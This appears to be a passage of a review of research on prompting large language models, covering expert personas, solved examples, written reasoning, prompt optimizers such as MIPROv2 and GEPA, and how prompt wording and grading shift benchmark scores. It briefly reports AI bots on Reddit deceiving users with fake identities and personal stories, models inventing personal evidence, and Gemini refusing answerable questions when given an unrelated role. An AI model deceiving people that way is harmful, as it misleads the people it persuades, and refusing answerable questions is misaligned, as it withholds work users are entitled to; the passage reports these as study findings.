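where do(R) means that someone sets the rating by hand. Gwern calls this an "EDT-like problem", after evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, even if the action does nothing to bring the outcome about. Writing one token at a time makes things worse. Once the model has produced "I've tried", those words are part of the text it has to continue, and a specific result is a likely way to go on.

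*Virtual Comments* also proposes putting the rating after the comment. The model first writes a comment without a label and then predicts its karma. Software samples many comments this way, discards those with low predicted karma, and shows the author the rest. Gwern suggests this because a model may be unable to write a good comment in a single pass without search or filtering.

This filter alone doesn't remove invented evidence. If it keeps each comment with a probability equal to the comment's chance of a high rating, the surviving comments have the same mix as before, with 24% reporting a test. A strict cut-off could raise that share. But the new order provides a finished comment to inspect, so a second check could reject claims of personal experience, which the model can't have, or look up the citations. Gwern thinks karma labels may work no better than random ones, or than generating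 comments at every rating level and picking the best.

Gwern gives no counts, so it's unclear how often base models do this. AI bots did something similar on a Reddit forum, where University of Zurich researchers ran them for four months to see whether they could change users' opinions. The Decoder reported that the bots posted 1,783 comments and supported their arguments with fake identities and personal stories. The bots were built to persuade people, not to earn high ratings, but made-up experience helps with both.

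Recent post-trained models seem to have much less of this problem, at least with expert roles rather than ratings. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, gave eight models real users' requests with and without the role each user had assigned, such as cardiologist or data scientist. A judge model scored the replies from 1 to 5 on how well they avoided unsupported statistics, citations and names. The role lowered this score by at most 0.12 points, and slightly raised it for GPT-5.4. The overall decrease was no longer significant once the team adjusted for length, so the roles seem to have added unsupported details mainly by making the replies longer. The judge did not look anything up, so some of these details may have been true.

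### Expert roles on questions with known answers

A model gets no credit on a multiple-choice test for sounding like an expert. Basil and colleagues used all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt, without solved examples. The personas in the prompts included world-class experts in eight fields, a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

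On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved any model's accuracy, even when the expert's field matched the question. The only significant gain was 9.8 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the role of a young child. With dozens of comparisons, a result like that can easily arise by chance.

On MMLU-Pro, expert roles gave no significant gain in five of the six models, and there were nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, where five expert roles raised accuracy. The engineering expert raised it by 8.9 points (confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain on the same questions, so the effect may be specific to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

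Roles with little knowledge had clearer effects. The toddler role lowered accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication. So these models respond to roles, and can answer as someone who knows less would. Expert roles didn't produce a matching gain, which suggests that the models' ordinary answers already use most of the knowledge that a role could bring out.

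When the prompt assigned Gemini 2.5 Flash the role of an expert in an unrelated field, the model refused to answer an average of 10.56 times in 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. These refusals lower the score but don't show whether the model could have answered correctly.

The Wharton study can't rule out small benefits. The reported intervals extend about 6 points on either side of the estimate, so a gain of 2 or 3 points could go unnoticed. Its system message also described the model as "a very intelligent assistant", so even the baseline contained a mild request for quality.

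*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found slightly better results for expert roles. It tested nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks with about 21,600 questions. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the role improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. A fixed role, such as "expert in math", had no significant effect on average, which agrees with the Wharton result. Expert roles helped or did no harm on history in every model, but hurt or failed to help on physics and engineering.

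More specific roles did raise average accuracy. A second model generated an expert role for each question at one of three levels of specificity, for example history, ancient history or Minoan civilization. Each step towards a narrower speciality added about 0.8 points. But a role like "expert in Minoan civilization" also reveals the question's topic, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this hint from that of the claimed expertise.

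Irrelevant details could lower accuracy more than expertise raised it. In the worst cases, giving the model a name or a favorite color lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. That figure reflects the worst of twelve names or six colors on each task, so the typical loss is presumably much smaller.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) make the strongest claim that expert roles reduce accuracy, in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They wrote twelve roles, eight of them experts matched to types of task, in versions of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens. They tested six open models on MMLU, a set of conversational requests called MT-Bench, and requests for harmful content. In their main MMLU comparison, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest.

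The size of the loss varied widely across the five models with full reported results. The last two in the table are small models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

| Model | MMLU, no role | MMLU, matched role | MT-Bench, no role | MT-Bench, matched role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.56 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 8.74 | 7.16 |
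| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 7.23 | 7.46 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 6.78 | 6.73 |

The role given to Llama-3.1-8B more likely disrupted how the model picked an answer letter than its recall of facts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role does interfere with recall, by putting the model into a mode for following instructions. But with a role that described a helpful assistant, not an expert, the model's score on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. With the same role, it still scored 68.0% on a group of miscellaneous subjects, down from 74.2%. Forgetting social science would not take a model below chance on one group of subjects and leave its score on another nearly intact.

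That is still a loss for anyone who uses the prompt, but it is weak evidence of damage to the model's knowledge. The models were also small and mostly from 2024, and the test compared the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the model write anything first.

### Style, format and tone

Roles might do better on open-ended requests, where graders also reward structure, tone and detail. MT-Bench has ten two-part requests in each of eight categories, and a judge model scores the replies from 1 to 10. In their main comparison, Hu and colleagues found that long expert roles raised the score by 0.65 points for extracting information, 0.60 for science and 0.40 for reasoning, but lowered it by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for maths. They conclude that roles help where format and tone matter and hurt where the model must recall facts or follow strict logic. In one example,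 a model drafted an email asking a supervisor for feedback. With the writing role, the draft gained a subject line and a numbered list of questions, and its score rose from 7 to 9.

The pattern is less tidy than the paper's title suggests. With ten requests per category, the margins of error are often around half a point, as large as most of the changes. It also isn't clear why reasoning should count as format when maths counts as knowledge. Across all eight categories, the matched roles raised the average by about 0.2 points for two models, left it nearly unchanged for two and lowered it by 1.6 for Mistral-7B.

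The effect on refusals is clearer. Assigning the role of a safety monitor raised the share of refused requests from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around safety training. This role directly describes the behavior the test measures.

Because roles sometimes helped, Hu and colleagues built a system called PRISM that uses them selectively. The model answers practice questions with and without a role, then judges the finished answers, as Gwern's filter does, comparing each pair in both orders. PRISM trains a small add-on using only the cases in which the answer with the role won both times. A switch turns the add-on on or off for each new question. PRISM raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall score across all the tests from 71.8 to 73.5 and left its MMLU accuracy at 71.7%.

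In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. One of the prompts gave it a general expert role, and another gave it a detailed role that a second model had selected for the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored six aspects of each answer's quality separately, without being shown which prompt had produced the answer.

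| Judge's score out of 5 | No role | General expert | Selected role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Average of all six aspects | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The average hardly moves because the gains in depth and the losses in clarity nearly cancel. The net effect depends on the question. When users wanted advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, the selected role raised the average from 4.38 to 4.40. When they wanted an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation, it lowered the average from 4.44 to 4.32. The answers with selected roles were also longer, and automatic graders can favor length, so part of the measured gain in depth may be due to length alone. The accuracy score, like the others, is the judge's impression rather than a comparison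 with known answers.

Ji and colleagues found a similar trade-off in newer models, with a larger loss. They took about 1,340 requests from real conversation logs and added instructions that a program can check, such as an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. The requests with and without a role were otherwise the same. The last two columns give the share of replies that met all the added instructions.

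| Model | Expert depth (1–5), no role | Expert depth, with role | Instructions obeyed, no role | Instructions obeyed, with role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 | 3.83 | 78.4% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 74.9% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 | 3.80 | 89.4% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 | 4.20 | 84.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.99 | 2.04 | 89.0% | 58.9% |

In one example, adding a role to the prompt changed the substance of the answer as well as its tone. The task was to find a way to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. With the words "as a data scientist" added, its answer dealt with the rarity of sepsis cases in the data and included a warning that giving a lot of fluid can be dangerous after a brain injury.

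But the request also asked for exactly eight sentences, which leaves little room for depth, and a model that ignores such a limit can more easily impress the judge. This may explain some of the trade-off, but not all of it, because the gains in depth remained after an adjustment for length. Adding an expert role to a test with a strict answer format could lower the score without changing what the model knows.

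The study doesn't settle whether roles make open-ended answers more accurate. The main judge rated most models' answers as more accurate with a role, but the direction of that effect changed with judges from other companies. Those judges also found gains in depth and completeness, and three human annotators mostly agreed with the main judge on both.

### Naming an author

There is little controlled evidence on whether asking for quality improves creative writing, although it should help most there because style is a large part of what readers judge. On the ten writing requests in MT-Bench, the writing role raised one model's score by 0.1 points and lowered the scores of the other four.

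The best studies of named authors test whether a model can write in the style of the author named. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programs. The people and models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The prompt gave far more than a name, including twenty excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

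*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that expert judges, drawn from the same 28 writers, preferred the human passage in 82.7% of these comparisons. The team then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time, and the experts preferred the AI passage in 62% of cases. The prompt for the trained model named the author and described the content but left out the twenty excerpts. So this model could write passages that experts liked, but even a long and careful prompt had not produced them. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of those from the further-trained models, which suggests that the prompt left many of the chatbot's habits in place.

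Chakrabarty and colleagues also recruited 516 college-educated general readers, who preferred the AI's writing even when it came from prompting alone. These readers showed no significant preference between the prompted and human passages on closeness to the author's style. A prompt that asks for quality can therefore produce text that satisfies one audience but not another.

Neither paper tested a plain prompt without the author's name and excerpts. They compared models with people, and prompting with further training, so they can't show whether naming an author produces better writing than asking for a good passage. The models are also from 2024.

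Gwern's practice has moved away from simply asking for quality. *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025) describes prompts that make a model brainstorm many versions, rank them and develop the best, with a person choosing among the results. Gwern considers this intensive search, together with personalization, critical for getting from mediocre output to good writing. Gwern supports this view with a series of published stories, poems and essays, but not with a blind comparison against a plain prompt.

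## Worked examples, written reasoning and automatic prompt search

Labels and roles describe the kind of answer the user wants. A prompt can also show the model solved examples or ask it to work through the problem before answering, and software can sample several answers and pick the most common one. People used to search for the best combination of these methods by hand, but programs can now do it.

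### What each method changes

The invented replies below respond to a simple question: "Pens come in packs of 6. Mia buys 7 packs and gives away 15 pens. How many pens does she have left?"

| Method | What the model receives | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | The question | She would have 27 pens left. |
| Solved example | "Cups come in boxes of 4. Tom buys 5 boxes and breaks 3 cups. How many are left? Answer: 17", then the question | Answer: 27 |
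| Written reasoning | The question and "Work through the steps first" | 7 packs hold 42 pens. 42 − 15 = 27. Answer: 27 |
| Voting | The reasoning prompt, five times | Final answers 27, 37, 27, 27 and 33, so the software returns 27 |

The solved example shows the model what form the answer should take. A grading script that looks for a line starting with "Answer:" would mark the first reply wrong and the second right, although both give the same number.

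Examples can also convey what the task is. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, had Llama-3-8B identify the species of iris flowers from their measurements. With a short instruction, the model was right 40.9% of the time, not far above the third expected from guessing among three species. Its accuracy rose to 94.1% with solved examples. The examples paired measurements with species, so the model could pick up the pattern from them.

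On another task, predicting heart disease from 13 facts about a patient, the score rose from 26.8% to 79.2%. Guessing on a yes-or-no question should score about 50%, so poor medical judgment probably doesn't explain the low score. The team cut replies off at 150 tokens, and many may have ended without a usable answer.

Written reasoning, or chain-of-thought, lets a model do more computation before it answers. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a one-token answer allows little computation for a problem with several steps. If the model first writes that 7 packs of 6 pens contain 42 pens, it can use the 42 in the next step instead of working out everything at once.

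Every step of written reasoning can go wrong. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) models written reasoning as n steps, each with probability ε of error. If errors are independent and the model never corrects one, the whole chain is right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 2% per step, that is 90% for five steps and 67% for twenty. Splitting a problem into steps therefore improves accuracy only if the steps are sufficiently easier than the whole problem.

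Voting reduces random errors. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one with probability p each time. The majority of five independent samples is then right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 60%, this comes to 68%, and with 25 samples it would be 85%. But if p is 40%, voting among five samples lowers accuracy to 32%, because voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, even when it is wrong. When wrong answers are spread over many values, as in the pen example, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Five samples also take about five times as much computation as one.

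### Searching for examples

DSPy is an open-source library for building programs from calls to language models. One program might write a search query, summarize the results, write a second query and then answer the question, with a separate prompt for each call. The user supplies the program, some practice questions and a metric, which is a rule for scoring the output. An optimizer then changes the examples in the prompts, the instructions or both, but not the model's weights.

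Bootstrapped few-shot with random search changes only the examples in the prompt. The optimizer runs the program on practice questions and, when the final answer passes the metric, saves the model's input and output at each step as solved examples. It assembles many sets of these examples by shuffling the questions, scores the program with each set and returns the highest-scoring set.

By default, the search in DSPy's BootstrapFewShot family compares about 16 candidate prompts, including one without examples and one with only ordinary question-and-answer pairs from the data. Each of the others holds up to four of the model's own successful solutions, plus enough ordinary pairs to make 16 examples in all. Before running a practice question, the optimizer removes that question from the prompt's examples so that the model can't copy the answer.

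Saving the model's own solutions is convenient because people usually have correct answers but no record of the steps that lead to them. But faulty steps can also lead to a correct answer, and the metric would still accept that solution as an example. If the user supplies held-out questions, the optimizer uses them to choose the best set of examples. Otherwise it reuses the practice questions, which favors sets that happen to suit those questions.

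### MIPROv2 and the joint search

MIPROv2 tunes instructions and examples together. It collects sets of examples in the same way, then prompts a model to draft instructions, giving it summaries of the data and the program, some successful examples and a random tip such as "be creative".

There are usually too many combinations to test them all. With 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples per prompt, a program with one prompt has 324 possible versions, and a program with two prompts has 324², or about 105,000. MIPROv2 therefore fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to propose combinations that look more like the high-scoring trials than the low-scoring ones.

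By default, each trial in DSPy uses a random batch of 35 validation questions. Every five trials, the optimizer runs the combination with the best average so far on the whole validation set, and at the end it returns the one with the highest score on the whole set. With 40 trials and 200 validation questions, this takes 40 × 35 = 1,400 runs for the batches and 8 × 200 = 1,600 for the full tests, plus the runs needed to collect examples.

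Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested the original version, MIPRO, with Llama-3-8B. They averaged each score over five runs of the optimizer.

| Task | Untuned | Instructions tuned | Examples tuned (random search) | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need two Wikipedia articles) | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotPotQA with extra format rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for a claim) | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
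| ScoNe (logic puzzles with negation) | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Iris | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Heart disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Tuning the examples helped more than tuning the instructions on every task but one. That task had unusual rules, such as writing people's names in lower case and ending every date with "Peace!". An instruction can state all such rules, but a few examples may not cover them. On the iris and heart disease tasks, tuning both did slightly worse than tuning examples alone, so a larger search space does not always produce a better prompt.

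### GEPA and learning from failures

MIPROv2 learns only that one combination scored higher than another. GEPA also uses the reasons for a failure. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe this loop:

1. Score the starting prompt on all the validation questions.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool and run it on three practice questions. Save the model's reasoning and any comments from the grader, such as an error message or a list of documents that the search missed.
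3. Show this record to a language model and ask it to rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three questions. If it scores higher than the old one, test it on all the validation questions and add it to the pool.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average validation score.

GEPA sometimes revises a prompt other than the one with the best overall score. Suppose prompt A solves eight of ten validation questions and prompt B solves four, including one that A misses. Because B may contain a useful idea that A lacks, GEPA can still select B for revision, though it does so less often than it selects A. On four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for a search that always revised the current best prompt.

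The rewritten prompts can be long and specific. For the second search in HotpotQA, the starting prompt told the model only to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version told it to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first article gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

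The three optimizers need similar amounts of work. In the table, a run is one pass of the program over one question, which may involve several model calls (four for HoVer's program).

| Optimizer | What it tunes | Practice and validation questions | Program runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Examples | DSPy suggests 50 or more | About 16 times the validation set, plus runs to collect examples |
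| MIPROv2 | Instructions and examples | DSPy suggests 200 or more | 2,270 to 6,926 in the GEPA experiments |
| GEPA | Instructions | 90 to 450 in the GEPA experiments | 1,839 to 7,051 in the GEPA experiments |

GEPA also needs a model to rewrite the prompts. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* estimates that a medium-sized search on a program with two prompts and 100 examples takes 12 to 36 calls to this model and about 1,740 scored runs. The rewriting can still cost more than the rest of the search if a much stronger model does it.

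Tuning GPT-4.1 Mini for all six tasks in the paper cost $86 with GEPA and $76 with MIPROv2. According to DSPy, a typical simple optimization costs around $2 and takes around ten minutes, but DSPy's *Optimizers* warns that a single GEPA or MIPROv2 search can cost hundreds of dollars in model calls.

### What GEPA achieved

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2. On Qwen3 8B, they also compared it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. GRPO used 24,000 runs per task.

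| Test score | Qwen3 8B, untuned | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini, untuned | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| IFBench (obeying exact output rules) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
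| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

The gains on HotpotQA are far too large to be luck on a test of 300 questions. The maths results are less certain because AIME 2025 has only 30 questions. The team asked each one five times, but GEPA's 10-point gain for GPT-4.1 Mini still amounts to three questions. GEPA's code repository reports a gain of the same size, from 46.6% to 56.6%, after 150 scored runs, with GPT-5 rewriting the prompts.

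According to the paper's subtitle, this method can outperform reinforcement learning. In these experiments it did so on five of the six tasks, and GRPO scored higher on the sixth, AIME. But GRPO raised the HotpotQA score by only one point in 24,000 runs, so a better training set-up might have raised it further. The main comparison also trained only a small add-on to the model's weights, though a check with full training on a version of HoVer gave a similar gap.

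GEPA also received comments from its grader, which contained information that GRPO and MIPROv2 never received. The comments can't fully explain GEPA's advantage, because two other prompt optimizers, TextGrad and Trace, also received comments and averaged only 59.1 and 56.3 with GPT-4.1 Mini.

GEPA instructs the rewriting model to add to the prompt any specialized facts about the task that it finds in the practice runs. Part of the gain in measured capability may therefore come from giving the model information it didn't have, rather than from bringing out an ability it already had. A search can also lower scores, as when a variant of GEPA that merges successful prompts reduced Qwen3 8B's IFBench score from 36.9 to 28.2. Tuned prompts can also overfit the practice questions, and according to DSPy, tuned examples tend to overfit more than tuned instructions.

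### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

Examples seem to have become less useful relative to instructions since 2024. They were clearly more useful than instructions for Llama-3-8B, whereas GEPA beats MIPROv2 on newer models without using any examples. GEPA is also a better optimizer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of examples. Running MIPROv2 on GPT-4.1 Mini with and without examples gives a cleaner comparison. The average score was 58.7 with examples and 57.1 without, but examples raised the score by 20 points on HotpotQA and lowered it by 8.5 on PUPA.

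*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested three pairs of older and newer models on writing 218 Python functions taken from real software projects. Each model answered five prompts three times for each function, giving 19,620 replies in total. One of the five, the few-shot prompt, contained two examples. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to think carefully and explain its answer step by step. A contrastive version added two good explanations and two deliberately scrambled ones, and a "program-of-thought" version asked the model to express its reasoning as code.

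The team dropped 23 functions because at least one reply contained no usable code. The table gives the share of the remaining 195 that passed their tests, averaged over the three attempts.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Contrastive | Program-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.9% | 46.2% | 41.4% | 45.3% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.4% | 43.6% | 41.5% | 46.3% | 41.0% |
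| Qwen2 7B | 36.9% | 34.9% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3% | 38.1% | 36.8% | 39.7% | 36.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.7% | 38.5% | 38.1% | 36.9% | 37.4% |
| Mistral Large | 40.7% | 45.5% | 39.1% | 45.6% | 39.0% |

Rudyk and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that newer GPT models gain less from these techniques while Qwen models continue to benefit substantially. The gain from few-shot examples fell from 4.3 points with GPT-3.5 to 1.2 with GPT-4o, but the contrastive prompt helped GPT-4o slightly more than GPT-3.5. The claim about Qwen is too strong, because the older model did worse with examples than without, and the newer one gained less than a point from ordinary examples and 2.4 points from the contrastive prompt.

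All of these differences are small, since one point is about two of the 195 functions. Khojah and colleagues had earlier found that examples raised GPT-4o's score by 3.9 points on the same functions. Rudyk and colleagues, who partly replicated that study, found about a third of that gain. The two estimates for GPT-4o therefore differ by nearly as much as the estimates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o within the newer study. The Mistral comparison is also hard to interpret because Mistral Large has about 123 billion parameters and the older model has 7 billion.

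Prompts with examples helped all three newer models, while prompts that only asked for step-by-step reasoning helped none. This makes sense because examples give information about what the function should do, which even a very capable model can't always guess. An instruction to think carefully adds no such information, and a model that already thinks carefully has little to gain from it. GPT-4o, the newest GPT model in the study, dates from 2024, so the results don't extend to models trained to reason at length.

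### Models trained to reason

Recent reasoning models are trained to reason without being asked. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes this as turning reasoning from a prompting problem into a training problem. Rudyk and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues on software tasks, in which OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, often did at least as well with a plain request as with an elaborate prompt. GPT-4o still benefited from more structure.

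Some models can reason at length or answer directly, depending on a few tokens in the chat template, the fixed text that software puts around a user's message. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studied such models, including Qwen3-8B. Several research teams had trained these models with the reasoning mode off and reported better results, but much of the improvement came from the model slipping back into its reasoning mode. Strengthening the effect of this training brought accuracy close to the original model's accuracy with reasoning on, but not above it. When the researchers reset the part of the model's internal activity associated with reasoning to its original values, most of the gain disappeared.

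So a few tokens that a user never sees can matter more than any instruction to think step by step. Anyone who tests such a model with reasoning off may underestimate it, and may later mistake an ability it already had for a new one.

Reasoning instructions can still affect these models in other ways. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, gave five small open models 120 maths questions with different instructions. Asking for very brief notes instead of full steps raised the score of Phi-4 Mini Reasoning, a model trained to reason, from 83 correct answers to 98. The same change lowered the score of Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary post-trained model, from 88 to 56.

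A closer look at 60 of the questions suggests why the reasoning model improved. Here Phi could write at most 2,048 tokens.

| Instruction to Phi-4 Mini Reasoning | Correct out of 60 | Median tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 28 | 2,048 |
| Give only the answer | 33 | about 1,445 |
| Reason concisely | 40 | 1,106 |

Phi wrote more than a thousand tokens even when told to give only the answer. With full reasoning, it often reached the token limit before finishing. The concise prompt corrected 14 wrong answers, and in 12 of those cases Phi had previously run out of tokens but now stopped on its own. This suggests that the concise prompt helped Phi finish its answers more than it improved its reasoning.

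Zhang and Zhang then repeated the comparison on 60 new questions. With the same limit, the concise prompt raised Phi's score from 37 to 45. With twice the limit, the first run showed no net change, and two repeats showed gains of 8 and 12 points that could be due to chance. The automatic grader sometimes gave credit for a number in the middle of Phi's reasoning. When the researchers counted only Phi's final answers, the gain at the lower limit was smaller and no longer statistically clear.

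Given the same concise instruction, Qwen2.5 typically wrote about four tokens. Its accuracy dropped by roughly 50 points because it had stopped writing out its reasoning. An instruction to be brief can therefore stop an ordinary model from writing out its reasoning, while only shortening the reasoning of a reasoning model. Evaluators should check how many replies hit the token limit before concluding that a prompt has improved or damaged a model's reasoning.

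Reasoning training doesn't protect a model from bad prompts. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for a prompt that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 without removing anything the model needed. The prompt it found added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. The prompt without the trivia contained the same placeholder but didn't cause this problem.

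### Using one model's prompt on another

A prompt that works for one model may fail on another. Zhang and Zhang ranked nine ways of asking for reasoning by their accuracy on each model, then measured how well the rankings correlated. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Among four of the models, the correlation between pairs averaged 0.39, ranging from 0.83 for Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B to −0.14 for Gemma and Phi.

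Prompts tuned by GEPA transferred much better. Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini, whose average score rose by 9.0 points. Tuning prompts on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised the score by 12.2 points with GEPA and 5.6 points with MIPROv2.

The two results are compatible if prompts transfer mainly the information they contain about the task. On HotpotQA, advice about what to search for is useful to any model, and GPT-4.1 Mini gained 27.7 points from the borrowed prompts, compared with 31 from its own. On the two maths tests, where there is less to explain, the borrowed prompts gave it 3.3 points instead of 10 and 1.1 instead of 5.9. Whether instructions about how long to reason help depends on what the model does by default, which varies far more from one model to another. The evidence for this explanation comes from one pair of models, with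 prompts transferred only from the weaker model to the stronger one.

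## Whether default prompts understate capability

The claim that default prompts understate capability is partly true by definition. The elicited score is the highest score over a set of prompts, so a default prompt in that set can't score higher, apart from noise. Only measurement can show the rest of the claim, which is that the gap is large and differs enough between models to change conclusions about them.

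If every model had the same gap, published scores would all be too low by the same amount and comparisons between models would still be right. For two models A and B,

E(A) − E(B) = [S(A, P₀) − S(B, P₀)] + [gap(A) − gap(B)]

The order changes only if the trailing model's gap exceeds the leading model's gap by more than the lead. In the invented example, Alder led Birch by 7 points under the default prompt, but Birch's gap was 9 points larger, so Birch came out 2 points ahead.

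The size of the gap also depends on what the alternative prompts can change. Rewording a question affects it much less than letting the model reason in writing.

### Formatting and paraphrase

Concern about default prompts grew out of studies of prompt changes that should not affect performance. Sclar and colleagues (2024) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. They found differences of up to 76 points on the same task, according to *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrases of the instructions with 20 models, 39 tasks and over 6.5 million test items. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

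Su and colleagues varied only the single character that separates the solved examples in a few-shot prompt, and tried 30 characters. On MMLU, the best and worst characters were 18 points apart for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. The team could rank any of the models first by choosing the character.

These differences are between the best and worst prompts, whereas the elicitation gap is the difference between the best prompt and the default. In the same study, GPT-4o's MMLU score was 78.6% with the best character, 33.0% with the worst and 69.3% on average. The best character was 9 points above the average and the worst was 36 points below it. Most of the spread comes from bad choices that a sensible evaluator could easily avoid. A line break was among the characters that worked well.

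Some of the spread also comes from the grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models from 2024 and early 2025 the same questions in 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, they first graded the four open models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, a common shortcut. Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25%, the same as guessing, to 90%. Labelling the options with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of the four models.

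The team then had a second language model compare each written answer with the correct one. The standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5, and the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the same four models. The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, where the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.50. A carefully built rule-based grader can do as well as a judge model. On a set of competition maths problems, a grader that recognizes equivalent expressions gave a correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge.

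The prompt given to a judge model can also affect measured capability. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judge's instructions in five ways and ranked four models each time. On SQuAD v2, a reading comprehension test, models changed position in 43% of the comparisons, and GPT-4o's rank ranged from first to third. The effect varied a lot by task, and each ranking was based on only 100 answers.

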